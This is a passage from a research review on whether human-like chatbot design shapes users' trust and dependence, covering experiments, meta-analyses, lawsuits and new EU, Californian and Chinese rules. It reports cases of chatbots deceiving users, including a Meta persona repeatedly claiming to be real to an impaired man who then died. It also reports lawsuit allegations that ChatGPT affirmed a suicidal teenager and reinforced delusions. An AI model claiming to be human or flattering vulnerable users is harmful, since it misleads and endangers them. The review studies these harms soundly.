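The missing condition can reverse the meaning. An earlier study of 32 people by the same team, Sou, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Older Adults' Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents*, gives coefficients of 1.30 for closeness and −0.65 for human-likeness. If these are standardised and come from a model with only those two predictors, the plain correlation between human-likeness and willingness to use the chatbot is

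r = −0.65 + 1.30 × c

where c is the correlation between human-likeness and closeness. No model can explain more than 100% of the variation, and for these coefficients that requires c to be at least 0.66. The plain correlation would then be at least 0.2. In other words, people who found the chatbot more human would have been more willing to use it on the whole. The negative coefficient applies only to a comparison between people who felt equally close to it.

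A human appearance may really put off some older people when it adds nothing to the conversation. But the effects of two such closely related ratings are hard to separate statistically, particularly with 32 people. The larger study also measured first impressions after a single session, and its outcome was intention to use the chatbot, not trust in what it says.

### Beliefs about consciousness and advice-taking

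Most surveys measure only what people say about their trust, but Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, also measured what people did. They asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness, for ten mental states related to experience (such as fear and happiness) and for ten related to intelligence (such as memory and planning). The participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what the researchers said was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own.

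People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general (r = 0.25), but they took slightly less of its advice (r = −0.10). A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit different hypotheses, gave strong evidence against a positive link between seeing ChatGPT as conscious and taking its advice, but could not distinguish a weak negative link from none. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took more of its advice, while those who credited it with more feelings took somewhat less.

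If Colombatto and colleagues had used only the questionnaire, they would have found the usual positive link and might have concluded that people who see a mind in ChatGPT rely on it more. They suggest that people may see a machine with emotions as volatile or biased, and so as a poor guide to facts. For relationship advice, they add, a capacity for emotion could matter more than intelligence. These results are still correlations, but measuring behaviour avoids the problem of taking both measures from one questionnaire.

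The advice in the experiment came from people who had answered the same questions earlier, and it was right 62.5% of the time, no better than participants' own first answers (62.7%). It differed from a participant's first answer on about 15 of the 40 questions, and the participant switched on about nine of those, which barely raised final accuracy, to 63.1%. Switching may still have been reasonable, because the real ChatGPT probably knows far more about national populations than the people whose answers were attributed to it.

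### Customers who don't know, and customers who are angry

Purchases are a form of reliance that companies can observe and that costs customers money. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment with more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the company didn't disclose that the caller was a chatbot, the chatbot sold as much as skilled workers did and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers learned at the start of the call that they were talking to a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers thought the disclosed chatbot knew less and had less empathy.

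This is a very large effect on behaviour, but it doesn't show that a human-like manner makes people trust a machine. The customers who bought from the undisclosed chatbot presumably thought they were talking to a person. Disclosure changed that belief but didn't require changing the voice or the sales script. If anything, the fall in purchases suggests that a human-sounding voice does little for sales once customers know it is a chatbot's. Purchase rates also don't measure whether customers bought something that suited them.

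Human-like design can also make a bad encounter worse. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) combined records from a telecommunications company with four experiments. Customers who were already angry when the chat began were less satisfied with a more human-like chatbot, thought less of the company and were less inclined to buy from it again. Customers who weren't angry did not react this way. The researchers argue that a human-like chatbot raises expectations of what it can do, and that angry customers respond badly when it falls short. Giving a chatbot a name and a smiling face may therefore do the most harm when it handles complaints, for example at a bank or airline.

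### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Following people over time can show how they change as they get used to a system, which a survey or a single sales call cannot. The team came from MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or a more expressive, engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person to have personal conversations, non-personal conversations, or conversations on any subject they liked.

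The main outcomes included loneliness and emotional dependence. People who are emotionally dependent on a chatbot feel that they need it and are distressed without it, which is different from trusting it.

Among people who used ChatGPT for equal amounts of time, the engaging voice produced the least dependence, contrary to what we would expect if human-like design creates dependence. On a five-point scale, dependence was 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice than with text, and 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice. With heavy use, the advantages of voice shrank, and the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more compulsive use than text.

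However, comparing people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time may understate the harm from the voices. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral one and 4.4 with text. Those who used ChatGPT for longer were also lonelier and more dependent. If an engaging voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them more dependent, the comparison leaves out that part of the harm. But dependent people may instead choose to talk for longer, and the experiment can't show which came first because the researchers didn't assign how long people talked.

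An automated analysis classed 47% of ChatGPT's text messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. People also disclosed more about themselves in text, perhaps because they could type in private. Because the three conditions differed in more than whether people heard a voice, the experiment can't isolate the effect of hearing one.

People who trusted ChatGPT more at the end of the four weeks were more dependent on it (a coefficient of 0.13) and used it more compulsively (0.05). Fang and colleagues measured trust only at the end, so trust may have led to dependence or the other way round.

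People assigned a voice of the opposite gender ended up lonelier (by 0.17) and more dependent (by 0.16) than others. If those are points on the scales, each difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation at the start of the study. The researchers list this result among their exploratory findings on personal characteristics, which they caution against reading as causes. But they assigned the male and female voices at random, so this comparison is less open to confounding than the one between people who trusted ChatGPT and people who didn't. The greater concern is that they looked at many characteristics, and some would appear to matter by chance. Earlier single-session experiments found little reason to match a voice to the user's gender. This result suggests that the match might matter over weeks, though for attachment rather than for belief in what the voice says.

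On average, people in the experiment became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with others. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### AI companions and loneliness

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Imagining the Digital Future, reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. People can use AI companions without trusting what they say. The Express Tribune describes a survey in which nearly three quarters of American teenagers had used AI companions, but half said they distrusted the advice. Those aged 13 and 14 were more likely to trust it than those aged 15 to 17, which is worrying if younger teenagers are also worse at spotting bad advice.

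In the largest recent survey, Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

This link doesn't show that AI companions make young people lonely. Lonely people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot for company, as the three-factor theory predicts. Moving to a new town could also make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or randomly give some people an AI companion and others none.

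At least 79% of the young people who used AI companions also had a strong friendship in person, so the survey also gives little support to the idea that companions mainly serve people with no one else. About 93% of all the young people surveyed had at least one such friendship. Even if the remaining 7% all used an AI companion, they would make up only about a fifth of the 33% who did.

National trends are equally weak evidence of cause. YouGov found that the share of Australians who reported being lonely fell from 39% in September 2025 to 29% in May 2026, while personal use of chatbots grew. A simple reading of the Gallup link would predict the opposite, but the fall doesn't show that chatbots relieve loneliness either. Only 15% of Australians had ever shared personal thoughts or feelings with a chatbot, so those conversations could explain the whole ten-point fall only if about two thirds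 of the people who had them stopped being lonely within eight months.

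## Meta-analyses that pool the studies

Surveys mostly find that people who see a system as more human trust it more, while many experiments find that human-like cues have little or no effect on trust. Researchers often try to settle such disagreements with a meta-analysis, which combines many studies into one average. They convert each result to a common scale, such as Cohen's d or a correlation, and give larger studies more weight. Suppose a study of 40 people finds d = 0.8 and a study of 400 finds d = 0.1. The plain average is 0.45, but weighting by the number of people gives

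(40 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.1) / 440 ≈ 0.16

An average can mislead when the true effect differs from study to study (heterogeneity). If a friendly manner raised trust by 0.5 in a game and lowered it by 0.3 at a bank, the average of 0.1 would describe neither. Publication bias also tends to make the average too high, because positive results are more likely to reach a journal. Adding more published studies makes the inflated average look more precise without correcting it. Analysts check for this bias by testing whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. They also calculate a fail-safe number, which is how many unpublished null results it would take to make the average statistically insignificant.

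### Experiments that varied the chatbot

Klein (2025), in *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, pooled 800 effects from experiments on text chatbots, reported in 142 papers and covering 41,642 people. Human-like cues improved people's responses by g = 0.36 (Hedges' g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.44. These responses include attitudes, feelings, rapport and behaviour as well as trust, so 0.36 isn't an estimate of the effect on trust alone.

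The confidence interval is narrow because there were so many studies, and it describes only the average. Its width also gives a rough idea of how much the effects varied. If the 199 data sets in the analysis counted about equally, the standard deviation of their effects was about

(0.44 − 0.27) / 3.92 × √199 ≈ 0.6

With about 200 people in each data set, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.14. On these assumptions, human-like cues would make people's responses worse in about a quarter of settings. Ferrario and colleagues report that the effect in Klein's analysis depended on whether the cues were verbal, how structured the conversation was, and features of the task.

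*Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) pooled 25 experiments with 4,525 people, comparing health chatbots that had better communication skills with plainer versions. The most common skill was empathy, and others included small talk, jokes and the chatbot talking about itself.

| Outcome | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
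|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of the chatbot | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.66 |
| Psychological outcomes, such as stress | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Use of the chatbot | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| Health outcomes | 0.18 | −0.13 to 0.50 |

People rated the more skilled chatbots more favourably but weren't clearly more inclined to use them. "Evaluations" combines trust with liking, satisfaction and perceived warmth, and "use" combines intentions with behaviour such as how much people disclosed. The health estimate comes from only three studies, and leaving out a single study can move it to 0.00 or 0.44.

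Some of the skills also change what a chatbot tells people. Qin and colleagues count explaining a diagnosis and summarising the user's symptoms as communication skills, and either could give someone a good reason to trust the answer more. The estimated effect on evaluations was 0.59 in mental health and 0.34 in medical information and advice, the category closer to the question about warfarin and ibuprofen. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

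Qin and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, though tests often miss it when there are only about 20 studies. The quality of the experiments is a bigger concern, since the team rated one of the 25 as having a low risk of bias and 11 as having a high risk. The effect on use also shrank by about 0.04 with each later year of publication, perhaps because sociable chatbots had become less novel.

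### Studies that correlated two ratings

In *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision*, Blut, Wang and colleagues (2021) pooled data from 11,053 people who had dealt with service robots, chatbots and other AI. They defined anthropomorphism as how human the system seemed to customers, whatever its design. People who found a system more human also tended to like it more (a correlation of 0.53), think it more intelligent (0.54) and intend to use it (0.35).

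The correlation with trust was weaker, at 0.19, and varied widely. Blut and colleagues estimate that 80% of the true correlations lie between −0.40 and 0.78, so in some settings people who find a system more human trust it less. The result also fails their check for publication bias, which counts how many missing null results would make the correlation statistically non-significant. With 24 correlations, the rule they used requires this fail-safe number to be above 130 (5 × 24 + 10), but it was 23. The plain average of the correlations was 0.35, so the larger studies must have found weaker or negative links.

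Blut and colleagues also found that human-likeness correlated more strongly with people's intention to use female robots (0.52) than other robots (0.31), and they advise service companies to choose female robots. This advice doesn't follow, because a stronger correlation means that human-likeness makes more difference to people's interest in female robots, not that people prefer them. Blut and colleagues had predicted the result because they assumed that customers find female robots less suitable for service work. The figure for female robots also comes from only 407 people.

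Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined surveys and experiments on AI assistants specifically in *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust*. They found a correlation of 0.28 between human-likeness and trust, the weakest of the seven links they examined. The correlation with trust was 0.43 for how well the assistant performed and 0.42 for how useful people found it. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend putting function first and using human-like features in moderation.

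They also separated practical uses, such as health care and finance, from uses that people enjoy for their own sake. The correlation between human-likeness and trust was 0.16 for practical uses and 0.35 for enjoyable ones. The correlation between performance and trust was 0.58 for practical uses and 0.29 for enjoyable ones. If these correlations are causal, the trust of the man asking about his medicines should depend much more on whether Maya is usually right than on whether it seems human.

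However, their estimate for human-likeness depends on few studies. They report heterogeneity of I² = 82%, meaning that chance explains only 18% of the variation between results. The formula is

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

where Q measures the total variation and k is the number of results. They give Q as 54.9, which makes k about 11. Splitting 11 results by type of use leaves only a handful on each side.

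In *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, Zhou, Zhao and Zhao (2025) pooled 62 studies with 18,878 people and found a moderate positive correlation between human-like features and trust, both overall and for movement, personality and voice separately. The overall correlation was stronger when the machine was a servant than when it was a collaborator, and for software than for robots with bodies. Voice was more strongly linked to trust inside organisations, while appearance and personality were more strongly linked to it outside them.

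The link was also stronger when people took part remotely than when they met the machine in person. This may be because people who judge a machine from a video rely mostly on its looks and voice, while people who work beside it can see how well it does the job. The same reasoning might explain the difference between servants and collaborators, since a collaborator's mistakes create problems for the user. But the studies weren't randomly assigned to be remote or in person, and they differed in many other ways.

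### Whether ratings give larger effects than cues

To compare the two kinds of result, they need to be on one scale. For an experiment with two equal groups, the conversion from d to a correlation is

r = d / √(d² + 4)

Another meta-analysis, *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026), pooled 1,191 effects from studies of customer service. It is especially useful here because some of the effects compare customers' reactions to a machine and to a human worker, while others are correlations between customers' ratings.

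| What the researchers compared | Kind of evidence | Size (r) |
|---|---|---|
| More and fewer cues; all responses (Klein) | Experiments | 0.18 |
| Better and worse communication; evaluations (Qin and colleagues) | Experiments | 0.22 |
| Better and worse communication; use (Qin and colleagues) | Experiments | 0.05 |
| Human and machine; trust in and satisfaction with the agent (Miederer and colleagues) | Experiments | 0.18 |
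| Human-likeness and trust (Zhang and colleagues) | Surveys and experiments | 0.28 |
| Perceived human-likeness and trust (Blut and colleagues) | Ratings | 0.19 |
| Perceived human-likeness and intention to use (Blut and colleagues) | Ratings | 0.35 |
| Perceived human-likeness and liking (Blut and colleagues) | Ratings | 0.53 |
| Perceived human-likeness; trust in and satisfaction with the agent (Miederer and colleagues) | Ratings | 0.66 |

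Correlations between ratings are mostly larger than the experimental results, sometimes several times larger. The exception is Blut and colleagues' figure for trust, which is no larger. Part of the gap arises because both Blut and colleagues and Miederer and colleagues adjusted their correlations upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires.

An innocent explanation for some of the rest is that cues such as David's friendly style make a system seem only slightly more human, so they can't raise trust much. Miederer and colleagues' data help to test this, because replacing a person with a machine changes perceived human-likeness a great deal (−0.60). If the correlation of 0.66 were entirely causal, the replacement should lower trust and satisfaction by

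0.60 × 0.66 ≈ 0.39

The actual drop was 0.18, less than half of that. In Miederer and colleagues' statistical model, a separate advantage for machines, worth about 0.20, accounts for the difference. That advantage could be real. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), whose data Miederer and colleagues extended, argue that customers sense both a social and a machine presence in such systems, and customers may value a machine's speed and reliability. But the numbers would be the same if general approval had inflated the correlation between the ratings, as it can in surveys. The 0.66 is also uncertain, since it comes from three results with 306 people in total.

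Even taken at face value, the correlations imply that design changes would have small effects on trust. In Blut and colleagues' data, having a voice correlates with perceived human-likeness at 0.33, and human-likeness correlates with trust at 0.19. If both links were causal and a voice affected trust only through human-likeness, the correlation between having a voice and trust would be 0.33 × 0.19 ≈ 0.06, or about d = 0.13. An experiment would need about 1,000 people in each group to detect that effect reliably.

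*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a smaller review, found the same split across five studies of human-like qualities, which averaged 197 participants each. The experiments mostly found no effect on trust, or an effect only under certain conditions. The one study that surveyed existing users of voice assistants found that those who saw their assistant as more human trusted its integrity more.

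Research on robots is the main evidence on the other side. *Talking body* cites a meta-analysis of 78 studies with about 6,000 people, in which human-like robots had a medium positive effect on trust. A robot's face and body may be stronger cues than a chatbot's name, but Zhou and colleagues found a stronger link for software than for robots, so this explanation is far from certain. *Talking body* also cites Blut and colleagues as evidence that anthropomorphism increases trust, although they found a weak and highly variable correlation.

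*Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* describes a consensus that patients trust AI more when it has human-like traits. Only four articles support this, on subjects as different as surgical robots and mental-health chatbots. One of them found that human-likeness affected people's intention to use a service only indirectly, through trust. This is the same kind of weak evidence as the indirect effect of the financial adviser named David.

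### Risky tasks

Miederer and colleagues also tested whether people judge machines more harshly when a task is risky. They sorted tasks by three kinds of risk: a poor result (as with financial advice), embarrassment or hurt self-esteem (as with private tutoring), and losing face in front of bystanders (as at a hotel check-in desk). The table gives the difference in perceived competence between machines and human workers. A negative number means people thought the machine was less competent.

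| Kind of risk | Tasks without this risk | Tasks with this risk |
|---|---|---|
| Poor result | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| Embarrassment | −0.16 | 0.03 |
| Bystanders | −0.14 | −0.42 |

People rated machines almost as competent as humans when a poor result was possible, and the ratings did not differ significantly for embarrassing tasks. Miederer and colleagues suggest that people expect machines to perform consistently and not to judge them. The man on warfarin has reason to fear a bad answer and might also be embarrassed to ask a pharmacist something he feels he should know. Based on these results, he would consider a machine nearly as competent as a person, whether or not it was called Maya.

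The comparison has limits because riskier tasks may also suit machines, such as calculating returns on savings. Judging by the coding averages that Miederer and colleagues report, about 70% of the effects came from imagined scenarios, in which nobody could have lost money or been embarrassed. The researchers also didn't test whether risk changes trust.

They conclude that companies may not need expensive human-like features, because a machine can seem warm and competent without seeming human. They base this on a comparison of two models. In the first, seeming human makes an agent seem warm and competent. In the second, people form all three impressions at once, and this model fitted the data much better. But in the first model, human-likeness has to explain the whole difference in warmth and competence between people and machines. That implies a competence gap of about 0.60 × 0.57 = 0.34,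 when the measured gap was 0.13. Human-likeness could still explain part of the gap, even if the first model is rejected. The advice may still be right, since a company can improve a chatbot's competence directly by making its answers more accurate.

### Eastern and Western users

Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between human-likeness and trust in Eastern samples and 0.18 in Western ones. Gupta and Chauhan (2026), in *Bridging the trust gap*, pooled 40 publications on chatbots and also found a stronger link in Eastern cultures. The link was weaker in more individualistic countries, where the culture places more emphasis on the individual over the group.

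This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both teams searched for English-language studies published up to 2024 and so probably pooled many of the same ones. They also disagreed about where usefulness matters more. Zhang and colleagues found that it was much more closely related to trust in the East (0.69) than in the West (0.23), while Gupta and Chauhan found a stronger effect in the West. The cultural results may therefore depend heavily on which studies each team included and how it classified them.

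The ten-country experiment's result for Japan conflicts with both meta-analyses. Zhang and colleagues class Japan as Eastern and advise companies to create human-like virtual characters for markets such as China and Japan, but Japanese users in the experiment reported less trust in a chatbot with a human-like surface design. The result for Brazil fits better, because Brazil is less individualist than the United States or Germany on the usual measures, and people there reported more trust in the human-like version. But both country results were exploratory.

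The conflict may arise partly from what the researchers measured. Japanese users who find a chatbot human-like could trust it more than other Japanese users do, even if giving it a name and an emoji puts most of them off. The correlation in the meta-analyses would then be correct but a bad guide to design. Correlations can also differ between countries because of how people fill in questionnaires. If people in one country give similar marks to everything they like, their ratings of human-likeness and trust will be more strongly correlated, whatever causes the trust.

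Dividing the world into East and West may also be too crude. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study, Japanese and South Korean ratings of how human the chatbot seemed were closer to American and German ratings than to Indian and Indonesian ones.

### Behaviour, long use and wrong answers

Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on the ethics of human-like language models. Only six reported empirical studies, using methods such as interviews, workshops and imagined situations. The papers often warn of over-reliance and emotional dependence. Some propose questionnaires, behavioural measures or monitoring of users after release, but Ferrario and colleagues found that researchers had mostly not validated such measures. Because the review included only papers that discuss ethics explicitly, its count leaves out many experiments on trust.

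The meta-analyses cover those experiments, but most of the outcomes they pool are opinions or intentions. Blut and colleagues' main outcome was whether people intended to use a system. Qin and colleagues had some behavioural results but combined them with intentions. They also note that few studies reported how long people had interacted with the chatbot or how much experience they had. Blut and colleagues found no link between human-likeness and rapport, and suggest that it might take longer to develop, which a single session can't show.

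None of these meta-analyses measures whether human-like cues make people accept more wrong answers. A person's plan to ask Maya about every new prescription would count as a favourable result in an analysis of intended use, even if Maya were wrong about ibuprofen. Meta-analyses can't measure this effect until more experiments include planted errors.

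## Reported harms from misplaced trust, and the rules that followed

Lawmakers have acted without waiting for those experiments, largely in response to individual cases in which someone confided in a chatbot or followed its advice and came to harm.

Reports of people confiding in a chatbot go back to ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum developed at MIT between 1964 and 1966. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program searched the user's sentence for keywords and applied the matching rules. Its most famous version imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts that users confided in it anyway, and that some wanted privacy to do so.

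In a 1976 book, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and so knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Chatbot developer Richard Wallace, in a popular retelling quoted by Seton Hill University, says she was outraged to learn that Weizenbaum could read the logs. In Weizenbaum's own account, other people accused him of spying, on a separate occasion when he proposed recording conversations.

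The secretary knew that ELIZA was a computer program, although Wallace concludes that it could "easily deceive a naive user". ELIZA gave almost no advice, so its users had little to believe. They trusted it with their secrets, and some overlooked that a person might read what they typed. A label identifying ELIZA as a computer program would have told them nothing new, but a warning that Professor Weizenbaum could read their messages might have changed what they wrote.

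### Deaths and lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that he had received tips from ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, he first asked ChatGPT for help with schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They blame a combination of design features, including a memory that kept intimate details, a manner that conveyed human-like empathy, and a tendency to affirm whatever he felt. OpenAI replied in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

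Reuters reported another case in August 2025. A 76-year-old man in New Jersey, cognitively impaired since a stroke, had exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot with the persona of a young woman. The chatbot repeatedly told him that it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died of his injuries. The chat carried a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's messages contradicted it.

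State governments have since brought broader claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the eight states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. They say OpenAI abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violent attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of "pretending to be their fake friend".

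OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, said no system can be perfect, and offered to work with states on industry-wide policies.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states coordinated the eight suits and share the same lawyers, and that the suits contain large identical passages. The suits are therefore not eight independent findings.

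### What a case can establish

A single well-documented case can show that a harm is possible. Chat logs can also show how the harm developed in more detail than most experiments can, because they record what the user asked, what the chatbot answered and how the conversation changed over months. Researchers could not ethically follow a suicidal teenager in that way in a laboratory study.

Individual cases can't show how often the harm happens. If 100 million people used a chatbot that had no effect on anyone, about 9,000 of them would still die by suicide within a year, at the worldwide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year. Some would have told the chatbot about their distress, and their families would find those conversations afterwards. But people whom a chatbot persuaded to ring a helpline have no reason to sue. To measure the risk, researchers would need to compare similar people who did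 and didn't use the chatbot.

It is also hard to tell what caused the harm in any one case. In their complaint, the Raines blame ChatGPT's memory, empathy and agreement as well as the content of its answers, much as the car named Iris combined several cues. A cold, unnamed system that gave Adam Raine the same information might have done the same harm, or he might never have confided in it. His state of mind before he used ChatGPT matters too, although a safe design has to protect vulnerable users.

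The evidence is stronger for one part of the states' theory than for the other. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted an AI more when it approved of their behaviour than when it disapproved, which supports the claim about agreeableness. They found no overall effect when they changed only the tone, so there is less support for the claim that an engaging manner creates trust by itself.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, looks for patterns across many accounts. It uses the term "parasocial trust" for treating a companion's judgements and advice as reliable, and counts 21 instances in which this occurred together with harm to the user's relationships or emotions. This count is more informative than one lawsuit, but it can't show whether the trust or the harm came first. Someone in distress may start to trust a companion because nobody else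 is listening.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's standard model. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

The protests show that some people were attached to a particular model, and that a company can cause distress by changing it. They don't show how many people felt this way, or whether those people believed the model's answers. The 0.1% figure doesn't show how common the attachment was either, because most users had no paid subscription and so could not choose GPT-4o. Some who complained also had practical reasons, such as preferring its writing style.

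Something similar can happen when a companion keeps its name but its behaviour changes. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* complained that the companion no longer sent "messages, gifts, flowers, and poems".

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) provides better evidence on cause. In this experiment, researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. The relationship-seeking versions made people sadder when their weekly conversations ended. People also felt better understood, were more comfortable sharing personal information, and relied on the AI more. Their attachment grew even as they found the conversations less appealing.

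This differs from the four-week ChatGPT study, in which an engaging voice produced slightly less dependence than text among people who used the system equally. One possible reason is that relationship-seeking changes what a chatbot tells the user, while a voice mostly changes how it sounds. The measure of reliance combines acting on the AI's advice, which may have been good, with wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. The researchers point out that growing attachment isn't necessarily a bad sign, because healthy human relationships also deepen after the novelty wears off.

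### Rules aimed at human-like AI

The European Union, California and China now all have rules for AI that people could mistake for a person or treat as one.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Belief or cue it targets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Applies since 2 August 2026 | The belief that the system is a person |
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The same belief, for chatbots that can meet social needs |
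| California's SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Signed on 10 September 2026; most duties start on 1 July 2027 | Claims to be human or have feelings, flattery and simulated romance, when the user is a child |
| China's interim measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Simulated personality and communication style in sustained emotional interaction |

The EU rule requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret that exception narrowly. A human-sounding voice or a profile picture of a person makes it harder for a company to claim that its chatbot is obviously AI. Calling the system an "assistant" is not enough to inform users. The rule doesn't ban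 any of these cues, so a company can keep the name Maya and the kind word about a sore back if it also says that Maya is an AI.

The Commission says one prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough. It expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as health or financial advice, AI companions, and systems that children or elderly people use. It also warns that people may start to ignore notices they see too often, which it calls "banner blindness".

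The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is narrower and defines a companion chatbot as one that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by having human-like features and sustaining a relationship. The operator must display a notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The law also requires a protocol for preventing content about suicide and referring users to crisis services, but this requirement concerns the chatbot's answers rather than its manner.

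An earlier version of the bill would have given all users the three-hour reminder. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, amendments limited the reminder to users known to be minors, replaced outside audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers, and the bill lost some supporters as a result.

Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, goes further for children. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human". They must also take such measures to stop it from expressing romantic interest, praising the child excessively, claiming a special understanding of the child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. By default, a child can use a companion chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. The California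 Chamber of Commerce (2026) opposed a version of the bill in April unless legislators amended it, while OpenAI supported the law.

Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that most of its new duties start six months later. But its text deletes SB 243's rules for known minors without giving a later date for the deletion. So unless another provision prevents it, children in California appear set to lose the three-hour reminder for the first half of 2027.

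China's measures come closest to regulating human-like design. Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, reports that they cover public services that simulate human personality traits, thinking patterns and communication styles to provide sustained emotional interaction. They restrict harmful content for minors, and Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, adds that providers are liable if they don't comply. An earlier draft, which Mayer Brown (2026) describes, would have required pop-up reminders when a user showed signs of excessive use and a prompt to take a break after two hours. It would also have banned services that imitate an elderly user's relatives and so draw on the user's trust in them.

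### Whether telling people helps

A label saying that a chatbot is a machine can correct people who think it is human, but most users already know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people discussed policy issues with a persuasive chatbot. Before the conversation, 494 of them saw a label saying that it was AI, 497 saw a disclosure that it intended to persuade them, and 509 saw neither. Afterwards, 98% of those who saw neither knew that they had talked to a chatbot, compared with 99% in the other two groups.

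Disclosing the intent to persuade did reduce persuasion. This may be because it told people something they didn't know and had a reason to act on, as a warning about the logs would have done for ELIZA's users. But fewer people remembered this disclosure than the AI label (79% versus 98%), so a longer or less familiar message may be easier to miss. Reducing persuasion also isn't always an improvement, because the chatbot can be right.

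If the media equation is correct, even a notice that everybody reads will not stop social responses. The evidence for some of those responses is weak, but Cheng and colleagues found that telling people a reply came from an AI did little to reduce the effect of its approval, which suggests that a notice may not do much to limit influence either.

Notices matter much more when people can't tell whether they are talking to a machine, as in the sales calls that Luo and colleagues studied. The case for the EU rule is therefore strongest for phone calls and impersonation, where it gives people information they lack. A notice alone may fail if the system contradicts it, as Big sis Billie did. The Commission's guidelines address this by requiring disclosure whenever someone asks what the system is or seems confused about it.

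No published experiment seems to have randomly given some companion users a reminder every few hours and others none, then compared how much they trust or depend on the chatbot. A reminder every three hours would miss most conversations, since people in the four-week ChatGPT study averaged only a few minutes a day. It would reach only unusually heavy users, who may need it most but probably already know that they are talking to a machine.

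Reminding people that a chatbot is a machine could also do harm. Someone who turns to a chatbot in a crisis because nobody else is available may find it painful to read that nobody is there, and may stop talking without turning to anyone else. People who think a machine won't judge them may confide more after a reminder, and those who believe machines are objective may put more trust in its factual answers. These are only possibilities, but they are good reasons to test a reminder before requiring it for millions of people.

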